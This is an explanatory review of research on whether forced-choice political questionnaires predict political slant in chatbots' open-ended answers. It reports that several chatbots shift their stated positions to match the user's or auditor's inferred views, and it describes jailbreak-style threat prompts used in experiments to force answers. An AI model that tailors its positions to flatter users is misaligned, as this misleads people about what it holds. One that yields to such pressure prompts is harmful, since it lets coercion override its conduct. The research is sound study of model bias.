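# Why forced-choice political orientation tests poorly predict bias in open-ended chatbot use

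## What political orientation tests are and what they report about chatbots

A political orientation test is a fixed questionnaire that turns responses to political statements into a position on one or more scales, such as left to right. People take these tests online out of curiosity, and voters in several countries use a related kind before elections. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and journalists have also given such tests to chatbots, and most of the results have been left of centre. These results attract attention because people use chatbots to look up facts and draft texts, and a political tilt in those answers could reach many readers. Whether a test score predicts such a tilt is harder to establish than the score itself.

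A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. This training produces a base model, which continues text but is poor at following instructions. Developers then tune it. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) summarises how OpenAI did this for the first ChatGPT. People wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a second model to reproduce such rankings and used its scores to adjust the chatbot. A political tilt could enter through the training text, the people who wrote and ranked answers, or the filters that companies add afterwards.

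### How the Political Compass Test works

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is often used in research on chatbots. The Political Compass, the website behind it, treats left and right as essentially economic and adds a separate social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) groups the test's 62 statements by theme: 18 concern personal social values, 14 the economy, 12 wider society, seven the respondent's country and the world, six sex and five religion. One statement reads "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so someone who thinks a statement is half right still has to agree or disagree.

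Each answer adds or subtracts points on one of the two axes, which both run from −10 to +10. The site does not publish the points, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out from outside. They submitted 372 sets of random answers, recorded the coordinates that came back and fitted a linear model to most of them. The model then reproduced the remaining results almost perfectly. In this reconstruction, a coordinate is a plain sum:

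$$C = b + \sum_{q=1}^{62} w_q(a_q)$$

Here $a_q$ is the option the respondent chose for statement $q$, $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points for that option, and $b$ is a constant. Each axis has its own set of points. Eighteen statements count only towards the economic axis and 43 only towards the social axis. One, about restraining the monopolies of multinational companies, counts towards neither. Because the economic axis has fewer statements for the same 20-point range, each economic answer affects the score more. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer.

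A score near zero is hard to interpret. Someone who answers at random will score near zero on average, with a typical scatter of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against calling a small model "centrist" on the basis of a near-zero score, since its answers may have little to do with the content of the statements. Zero also doesn't represent the average voter in any particular country.

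There is also some doubt about what the social axis measures. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the PCT and two other online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values. The economic scores agreed closely across all three, with correlations above 0.9. But the PCT's social score had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority scale of SapplyValues and a strong one (0.72) with its scale of cultural progressivism. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority. That may go too far, because the same score correlated at 0.74 with the authority scale of 8Values. The tests seem to define "authority" differently, so a model that scores as libertarian on the PCT may not do so on another test.

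### Other questionnaires, and how researchers give them to a model

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, builds much of its political typology quiz from pairs of opposed statements. Respondents choose the one that comes closer to their view, "even if neither is exactly right". Many quiz-takers disliked this, and Pew defended the format in *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* (2014). It argued that most people lean at least slightly one way on such questions, and that no single answer decides the result, because the quiz uses the combination of answers (23 in that edition) to place a person in a group of like-minded people. This defence is reasonable for human respondents, but it assumes that they already have a leaning, which needs separate evidence in the case of a language model.

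Researchers can use opinion polls to compare a model's answers with the public's, instead of giving the model a ready-made score. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans and recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer option. It then measured the distance between these probabilities and the distribution of Americans' answers, both nationally and within 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. The distance takes the order of the options into account, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all".

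In voting advice questionnaires, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer, users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a few dozen current proposals. The website then calculates how closely their answers match each political party's positions.

Many chatbots reply to a test statement with arguments for both sides, or with a remark that they have no political opinions. Researchers usually respond by using forced choice, a format or instruction that makes the model pick one of the listed options. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 studies that had applied the PCT to language models by February 2024 used forced choice. A model's *lean* is the position that a test then assigns to it.

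### What the tests have found

Early studies found similar results. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat, the Dutch StemWijzer and the PCT, repeating many in altered form for a total of 630 prompts. On the German questionnaire, its answers matched the Greens best, at 72.4%, and the nationalists worst, at 38.2%. The Dutch green party was also the closest match on the StemWijzer, and the PCT placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant. Because the Greens had won 14.8% of the German vote in 2021, the researchers saw a gap between ChatGPT's answers and the public's views.

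Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, tried to avoid relying on the PCT's scoring. They put its questions to ChatGPT 100 times, and then again with the instruction to answer as an average Democrat or an average Republican. The default answers correlated at 0.96 with those of the imitation Democrat and at −0.12 with those of the imitation Republican. They matched similarly closely when ChatGPT imitated supporters of Lula in Brazil and of Labour in Britain. However, the method depends on how accurately ChatGPT imitates these groups, and on the same question ChatGPT often agreed in one run and disagreed in the next.

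In the broadest of the early surveys, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each. He asked every question in a fresh conversation, with varying instructions to choose an answer, and used another language model to match the reply to one of the options. When a chatbot declined, he tried again, up to ten times. On the Political Compass Test (PCT), the average was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, well into the libertarian left. Most of the other tests also found a lean to the left, but the Nolan Test, a two-axis questionnaire, classified most of the same chatbots as centrist. Chatbots varied widely in how often they declined. About a third of GPT-4's replies contained no usable choice, mostly because it claimed to have no political preferences, but the final score doesn't show this because he retried those questions.

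Work published in 2026, on models from 2025 and early 2026, mostly confirms the left lean. Sakhawat and colleagues place about 96% of their models in the libertarian-left quarter of the PCT. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the PCT, Pew's typology questions and 1,540 Pew survey questions. All six leaned left on all three. Their answers to the survey questions were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' in 57–63% of cases, and in 75–82% of cases on the questions where the two parties' supporters differ most. Models also lean left on Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), all 66 models tested landed in a narrow centre-left region, closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party.

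Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the usual exception, though not a consistent one. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the US think tank Brookings, gave seven chatbots the PCT and Pew's quiz. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the PCT since earlier testing, yet Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Google's Gemini refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much of the time. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play conversations instead of a questionnaire, also placed seven of eight models on the liberal side. Grok's average was slightly conservative, but its results varied too much to distinguish that average from zero.

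How far left a model appears depends heavily on the test and the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), since extended to models from 2026, had 43 models vote on bills as members of Congress, decide cases as Supreme Court justices and answer a national survey as voters. Compared with voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, some well to the left of the average strong Democrat, but compared with legislators on the main party dimension, the models were spread across the gap between the two parties. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative in the legislative exercise and among the most liberal in the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction. Both exercises use fixed answer options, so the ranking of models can change from one such test to another, even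 before free text is considered.

Part of the lean seems to come from tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three model families and found that the tuned versions of all three were further left, near the average strong Democrat. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that tuned models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

### From a test score to a prediction about use

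A chatbot's questionnaire scores matter mainly because readers infer from them how it behaves in ordinary conversations. Hartmann and colleagues asked what would happen if chatbots spread a political ideology in such conversations with millions of users. They approached the question with questionnaires and called for studies of real conversations. The inference from test to use has three premises.

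1. The score reflects a stable disposition of the model.
2. That disposition also governs the model's answers in free text.
3. Users ask for things in which the disposition can show.

If all three hold, the score predicts *slant*, the degree to which a particular free-text answer favours one political side.

In the study of testing, reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when irrelevant details change, and predictive validity is how well a score predicts the behaviour it is meant to tell us about. The written theory exam for a driving licence is reliable if a candidate gets nearly the same mark on Monday and on Thursday, with the questions in a different order. It has predictive validity if people with high marks go on to have fewer accidents. An exam can easily be reliable without having predictive validity, since knowing the road signs is only part of driving well.

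Low reliability would be evidence against a stable political disposition. If using a synonym in the question or reordering the options changes a model's score substantially, the score partly reflects the questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel produced large shifts by changing only who the questioner claimed to be. A weaker claim, that a model has a stable disposition within a given set-up, can still hold despite such results. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as a regular pattern in the positions it expresses under a given role and set of instructions, and they accept that one model may have several such patterns. But a score defined this way describes the set-up used in the test, so applying it to a student asking for help with an essay requires a further reason.

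Test scores would not predict slant in free text if a model took one position when forced to choose and another when left to write, as Röttger and colleagues found when they compared the formats. They would also fail to predict it if models with quite different scores produced equally slanted text. Sakhawat and colleagues studied a related question, whether test scores are linked to errors in judging the political bias of news articles, and found no statistically significant relationship. They tested only 26 models, so they could have missed a modest one, and labelling articles is a different task from writing an answer.

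Records of what users type provide evidence about the third premise, which would be doubtful if users seldom raised politics or if their political requests left little room for a stance. Röttger and colleagues point out that users do not typically ask chatbots survey questions. This is a good reason to distrust the test format, but it does not refute the premise, because a request for a speech on rent control is not a survey question either, and a disposition could still show in the speech.

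A test score might predict only the direction of a chatbot's slant, or also its size, the issues on which it appears, and which of two models is more slanted. Direction is the easiest of these to predict and, for these tests, the least informative. Some 96% of models land in the same quarter of the chart, so one can guess that the next model will be left of centre without running a 62-item questionnaire. A test is worth running on a new model only if it correctly predicts at least some of the differences between models or between issues.

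## Forced answers compared with free answers

Researchers can learn different things from a chatbot's response to a PCT statement, such as "the rich are too highly taxed", depending on how freely the chatbot may respond. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues put all 62 statements to language models in several formats, and later critics of forced choice often start from these experiments.

In the forced format, the prompt asks for the model's opinion of the statement, lists the four options and ends with an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options. Only answer with the label." If the model replies "disagree", its economic score moves to the left. Without that instruction, the model might have added that the answer depends on the country, or on whether one means income or wealth.

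If the researcher drops the last instruction, the model may well reply that as an AI it has no personal opinions, and then give arguments on both sides, such as that high earners already pay much of the income tax and that large fortunes often grow untaxed. The PCT has no score for such a reply, so the researcher has to ask again or apply more pressure to get a result.

Röttger and colleagues also turned the statements into writing tasks. In one, the model has to write the first post of a personal blog, giving its opinion on the statement. A post about taxing the rich would show which arguments the model chooses and what it concedes to the other side. But to compare these texts with the multiple-choice answers, the researchers reduced each one to "agree", "disagree" or "neither", which removes most of that detail. The model also has to give its own opinion in the blog task, whereas a person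 who wants a post about taxing the rich may already have a view and ask the model to argue for it.

### The 2024 experiments

The ten forced-choice studies in Röttger and colleagues' review forced answers for different reasons. Some did so only to get answers that the PCT could score. Others treated forcing as a way to uncover the model's real views, and one described its prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The remaining two studies let models write freely, but then used a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to label each reply as either agreement or disagreement, so a balanced reply still counted for one side.

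In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the four options without instructing them to choose one. The models, all since superseded, were two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral 7B. A reply was valid if it picked exactly one option. Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid reply to any of the 62 statements, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The older Mistral 7B had the highest rate of valid replies, at 75.8%.

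All 12 studies in the review tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else. GPT-3.5 therefore had the most published PCT results, but at least by early 2024, it produced almost no scorable answers when it wasn't forced to choose one.

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were outright refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63% of the replies and for only one side in 22%. A user who received a one-sided reply would have read a partisan argument alongside a disclaimer of neutrality, and the PCT would have recorded nothing. Removing the forced choice from a questionnaire isn't enough to solve this problem, because someone still has to read and classify the text.

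The researchers tried four increasingly forceful instructions to find out how much pressure it takes to get a valid answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The next added that the model had to pick one of the four options. The third claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the last added that the user's grandmother would also die. The threats imitate jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

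The models reacted very differently. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions, while GPT-3.5 gave them at least 80.6% of the time. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned harmful consequences. The older Mistral 7B complied every time. The researchers measured only whether answers were valid, so the experiment doesn't show how far pressure moves a model's political position. The results do complicate comparisons between models, because the same forcing prompt will get complete answers from some and hardly any from others. The researcher then has to fill in the missing answers. According to Röttger and colleagues, Rozado picked an answer at random when repeated attempts produced no usable reply. Since random answers pull a PCT score towards zero, a model that often declines can look more moderate for that reason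 alone.

Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text answers only for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using the versions that had given the most valid answers. They wrote ten free-text tasks, including the blog post, a newspaper commentary, a podcast interview and a town hall meeting. GPT-4 classified the texts and matched the researchers' labels at least 99% of the time on a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. The free-text answers also varied between tasks. GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 of the statements in at least one task and disagreed with them in another, and Mistral did so with ten.

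However, even the free-text prompts told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so both formats discouraged the balanced replies that had been most common without forcing. The experiment therefore compares picking a side from a list with arguing for a side in prose. It also leaves out the models that hedged most, such as GPT-4, whose free-text answers might have differed even more from their forced choices.

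All the changes went one way, which suggests that they may have little to do with politics. If a model tends to agree with statements in a questionnaire but not when it writes an opinion piece, many of its answers will change from agreement to disagreement regardless of the subject. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, cite earlier evidence that language models favour affirmative answers, a known problem with agree/disagree questions. Röttger and colleagues also noted a general tendency to disagree in the free-text format. Of the 200 texts they labelled by hand, 79% disagreed with the statement.

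The direction of the changes is largely consistent with this explanation. Röttger and colleagues report that in free text both models moved mostly to the right on the economic axis and towards the libertarian end of the social axis. The economic result rests on very few statements. Rightward moves made up 66.6% of the changes for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral, which works out at four out of six and seven out of ten. On the social axis, where each model had 13 changes, libertarian moves made up 84.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for Mistral, or 11 and nine changes.

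The social axis isn't balanced. Debevc and colleagues found that agreement is the authoritarian answer for 31 of its 43 statements, such as "good parents sometimes have to spank their children". A model that changed from agreement to disagreement on randomly chosen social statements would therefore move towards the libertarian end about 72% of the time. Mistral's figure is close to this, and GPT-3.5's is higher by fewer than two statements.

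These changes are weak evidence that either model has different politics in free text, but much stronger evidence against using a forced answer to predict a written one, since the forced and written answers contradicted each other on about a third of the statements.

### Newer tests of the same contrast

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, dropped the demand for a clear stance. They gave 11 models 89 statements from the PCT and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of social and political attitudes. Each statement appeared in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version expressing the opposite political view. Of the ten prompt formats, one asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and nine let the model reply freely. Running each prompt three times produced 88,110 responses, which a classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement, neutral and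 unrelated.

Their measure of bias gives neutral answers a role that they cannot have in the PCT. For the statements belonging to one political side $d$, let $A_d$, $D_d$ and $N_d$ be the numbers of replies that agree, disagree and stay neutral. Then

$$B_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad B = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The total $B$ runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements, disagrees with 20% and stays neutral on the rest, which gives $B_{\text{left}} = 0.4$. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, then $B_{\text{right}} = -0.2$ and the total is −0.3. Neutral replies pull the score towards zero. A model that agrees equally often with both sides scores zero, so a general tendency to agree isn't counted as a political leaning.

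No model leaned clearly right. In all three families of open models, the tuned versions were further left than the base versions however the questions were asked, so forced choice doesn't fully explain the left lean. The size of the lean varied with the model and the statements used. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and GPT-3.5 looked further left on the PCT statements than on those from the World Values Survey. Asking for a rating moved the scores far more than rewording a free-text request did, and the shifts followed no particular pattern, so a researcher can't correct a forced-choice score by subtracting a fixed amount.

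Faulborn and colleagues also gave an example of how agreeable a model can be in free text. GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The researchers discarded about a third of the replies because the classifier was not confident enough about them, which weakens the study. Hedged replies were probably harder to classify, and if so, the remaining replies would overstate how often the models took sides.

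In 2026, Debevc and colleagues tested an intermediate format on the PCT, in which the model first writes freely and then picks an option. They used open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. The final pick matched the text in 95% of cases where both contained an unambiguous answer. Compared with a direct pick, writing first moved the average position 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, but these shifts were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The shifts were larger, at 1.91 and 1.54 points, when the Qwen models used their "thinking" mode, which generates a long chain of reasoning before the answer. But only 12 prompt set-ups per model were directly comparable, so the exact sizes mean little. The economic shift is also in the opposite direction from the one Röttger and colleagues found. Free text doesn't seem to have a fixed effect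 on a model's score, and the effect may depend on the model, the task or the reasoning that comes first.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) applied a similar test to geopolitical bias. Seven models had to choose between two answers, once immediately and once after explaining their reasoning in a sentence or two. Six leaned the same way both times, and the seventh was nearly neutral both times. This is good evidence that forced picks are not just noise. But the models still had to choose after explaining their reasoning, and they did so at least 97% of the time.

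In an experiment reported in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a model completed open-ended sentence beginnings on political subjects, typically with a balanced list of views. The study suggests that the left lean in earlier research may be an artefact, because the default answers a model gives when it has to choose happen to match those that the questionnaires count as progressive. This explanation does not cover every case, since Faulborn and colleagues also found a left lean in free text. But taken together, these experiments suggest that whether a model has to choose matters more than whether it writes prose. A model that reasons at length and then has to pick mostly ends up on the same side as before, but it may not take a side if nobody asks it to.

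Free-text answers are also unstable. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten contentious topics in both formats and found that political assumptions in the question, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services, had a particularly strong effect on free-text answers. The format may also change how models rank against each other. Outside politics, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the model with the highest bias score in one multiple-choice test had the lowest in free text.

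### The case for forcing an answer

The best argument for forced choice is that a balanced answer can hide a preference. A model might present both sides of every debate and still choose the left-wing policy each time someone makes it choose. It would be odd to call such a model neutral, and a forced choice is a quick way to detect the preference. The preference could also affect ordinary answers in ways that are easy to miss, such as by giving one side better arguments or the last word.

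A second argument for forcing answers is that users also press for verdicts. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal and gets a survey of opinions may well reply, "Yes, but what do you think?" If chatbots then state a position, a forced-choice test only produces sooner the kind of answer that users would get anyway.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested how current systems respond to this kind of pressure by running 7,500 scripted conversations with six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Google's open model Gemma 4. In most conversations, a simulated user first revealed a view on the topic through small talk. The user then asked the main question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a response as a refusal if the system kept discussing the topic without taking a position. Many earlier studies had recorded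 only explicit refusals, which are rare.

On abortion, GPT-5.5 took positions with users of all political views, Gemma 4 refused everyone, and Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Every system adapted to the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which Timoneda included as a question with nothing at stake. All of the systems can therefore take sides, so reticence about abortion is a policy.

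These results support the second argument for GPT-5.5 and undermine it for Gemma 4. A forced-choice test would assign both models a position on abortion, but a user who pressed Gemma 4 as these simulated users did would never see it. Even with GPT-5.5, users see positions that vary with their own views, which a single test score can't represent. Timoneda's simulated users were also scripted to press for an answer, so conversation logs are needed to find out how often real users do this.

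Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model would not take a side by default, it seems unjustified to draw conclusions about it from the side it picks when forced. That is too strict as a general rule, because a forced answer shows what the model does when it has to choose, and some applications require it to choose. For instance, a voting advice tool might ask a model for a plain yes or no on each proposal, and a forced-choice test would closely resemble that use.

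For ordinary conversation, however, the objection is sound, because a forced choice doesn't show how often a model takes sides when it doesn't have to. Two models that choose the same option on every PCT statement would get identical scores, even if one gave one-sided answers to 80% of ordinary political questions and the other to 10%. Users of the first would see slanted text eight times as often. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble the application people are worried about and limiting claims to the setting tested.

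### The Washington Post's 30-word test

A question can be open-ended and still restrict the answer a great deal. In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots without giving them answer options (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). But the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, included the lines "Write no more than 30 words" and "Write at the 9th grade level". A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

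OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. For example, it endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, the subject of the PCT statement at the start of this section. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Some coverage had little nuance, such as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

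The companies disputed the results. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more room for context when it discusses politics. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini.

The Post took its questions from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who wanted something closer to real use than a political quiz. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that quizzes don't really mimic how people interact with these tools. The study used the same system prompt but allowed longer answers. The Post also asked each question five times and found that the share of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. The best defence of the Post's design is probably Gemini's result. All the models had the same 30-word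 limit, and Gemini usually fit in both sides, so the limit alone can't explain why OpenAI's model did not.

But the limit can make a difference between models look much larger than it is in normal use. One critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the restrictions step by step and published the code and data. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

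| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the Post's system prompt | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt, contested questions only | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row addresses a separate criticism, the choice of questions. Some of the Post's questions had a "right-leaning" answer that few conservatives would support, such as using the military to conquer new territories for resources, so a model that rejects conquest counts as left-leaning. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule is reasonable, but the last row reflects both the removal of questions and the removal of restrictions, so only the rows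 above it show the effect of the prompt. For GPT-5.5, changing the prompt alone cuts the share of one-sided answers by more than half.

The same critic also had language models score the answers to the contested questions more strictly, checking whether an answer favoured one side even if it mentioned both. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The scoring models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also developed the two models tested, but manual spot checks supported the scores. If these figures are right, the Post's test identified the correct direction of bias and ranked the two models correctly, but greatly overstated how often their users get only one side of an argument.

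## Changes of wording, answer order and language

Removing a word limit changes a chatbot's task, so its answers can be expected to change too. Changes are more worrying when the task stays the same. If a model agrees with a statement about taxes when the prompt asks for its "view", it shouldn't disagree when the prompt asks for its "opinion". Switching answers because of such a rewording, or because the answer options were reversed, is a sign of low reliability.

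Published results on wording seem to conflict, largely because researchers measured different things. Some have moved a model's Political Compass Test (PCT) score by several points with a one-word change, while others find that wording hardly matters.

### The ten paraphrases

Of the 12 PCT studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. When Hartmann and colleagues negated the statements in one of these studies, ChatGPT stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but its result was much more centrist.

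Röttger and colleagues then wrote ten versions of the question introducing each statement, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". They kept the statement, the four options and the forcing instruction the same. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so that differences in the answers would come from the wording.

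Mistral 7B moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), with the economic score first, when the question asked how it "perceives" the statement instead of asking for its "perspective". GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when "state your opinion" replaced "perceive". Each move is about three points on the chart, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 election chart, partly because the website places the two politicians close together.

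GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". But both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings, and each model consistently agreed or consistently disagreed with most statements. The three-point moves are the worst case because they compare the two wordings with the most distant results. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later models would be more consistent.

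### Newer models and the same ten phrases

In 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues used the same ten phrases with seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. Across the wordings, each model's PCT scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the model's own average) of 0.1 to 0.4 points per axis. The highest and lowest of ten results are usually about three standard deviations apart, so the gap between them would be roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points, compared with the earlier 2.4-point shift in Mistral's economic score.

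The models are probably steadier, but the set-up may also have made their answers more consistent. The prompt told the model that it was answering a standardised survey for academic research, listed the permitted codes and required exactly one of them in a fixed format. Only a single line of this long prompt varied, whereas the earlier experiment varied the whole opening question.

Sakhawat and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an identical prompt ten times. Its economic score varied more across these repeats than across the ten wordings (0.72 points against 0.23), so the choice of introductory phrase had no visible effect beyond chance. Yet its average economic score was −5.3 in the repeats and −6.3 in the wording experiment, although the prompts differed only in whether they contained an introductory phrase. Either adding the phrase shifted the score by a point, or something else changed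 between the experiments, such as the version of Gemini that Google was running. In either case, testing ten paraphrases of one prompt can underestimate how much a score varies between studies.

### How a score can be stable and still move

The main result of Sakhawat and colleagues is that model identity explains more than 90% of the variance on eight of the nine axes in their three tests. Their measure, eta squared (η²), is the share of all the variation in a set of scores that goes with one factor, in this case which model gave the answers:

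$$\eta^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\text{sum of squares between models}}{\text{total sum of squares}}$$

An invented example with two models and two wordings shows how this share can be high even when wording matters:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6 | −5 | −5.5 |
| Model B | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |

The average of all four scores is −3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 6.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 = 17. To isolate the differences between models, we can replace each score with its model's average. All four then lie 2 points from −3.5, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 2² = 16. Model identity therefore explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, yet each model's score still changes by a full point when the wording changes.

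Röttger and colleagues looked at how far a score moves, while Sakhawat and colleagues compared such movements with the differences between models, so their findings can both be right. A researcher can use either wording to find out whether model A is further left than model B, as long as both models get the same one, but can't ignore the difference between wordings when reporting model A's position.

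The share of variance explained by model identity also depends on which models are compared. Suppose we replace model B with a model C that scores −5 and −4. The wording effect is still one point, but the share falls to half. A score of −5 could now come from either model, so comparing A's score in one study with C's in another would be pointless.

The real data show a similar effect. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the economic axis, while the other six models scored between −2.5 and −6.3. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, model identity explains about 99% of the economic variance with Grok and 96% without it, so the high share does not depend on this outlier. But the averages for Llama 4 Maverick and one of the Qwen models were only 0.14 points apart, and for these two alone the share would be about 15%. The test separates Grok from Gemini very well but can barely distinguish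 between two models in the middle of the group, which a buyer or regulator comparing similar products would need it to do.

Wording accounted for at most 2% of the variance on any axis, but this figure only counts shifts that the models share. If one wording moves some models left and others right, the shifts cancel out in the average for that wording and count as unexplained variance. On the authority scale of SapplyValues, model identity explained 73% of the variance and wording 1%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Each model answered only once per wording, so it is impossible to tell how much of that quarter is random and how much comes from models reacting differently to the same wording.

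### Agreement on individual answers

Aldahoul and colleagues compared individual answers instead of total scores. Their standard prompt told a model to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose a policy. They repeated 92 survey questions with other verbs, such as "imagine", then without any role, and finally with the instruction to answer "as an LLM". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

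$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a model supports half of the policies under both wordings, chance gives 50% agreement, so a κ of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers match.

The average κ was 0.77 with the other verbs, 0.72 without a role and 0.62 with "as an LLM". If we again assume an even split, the other verbs changed about 11 of the 92 answers and "as an LLM" about 17. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb, which seems too strong for individual answers, though changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a total score. κ also varied a lot between models. With the other verbs, GPT-4o reached 0.96 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B only 0.47.

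Refusals explain only part of the drop for "as an LLM", where the researchers counted a refusal as a changed answer. Claude 4.6 Sonnet still took a side on 98% of the questions, and its κ for those answers alone was 0.60. The drop matters for predicting use because few people ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter. The average agreement figures cover only models that usually answer. They leave out ten of the 43 models, including all five Gemini models, because those ten took a side on fewer than half of the questions under at least one wording.

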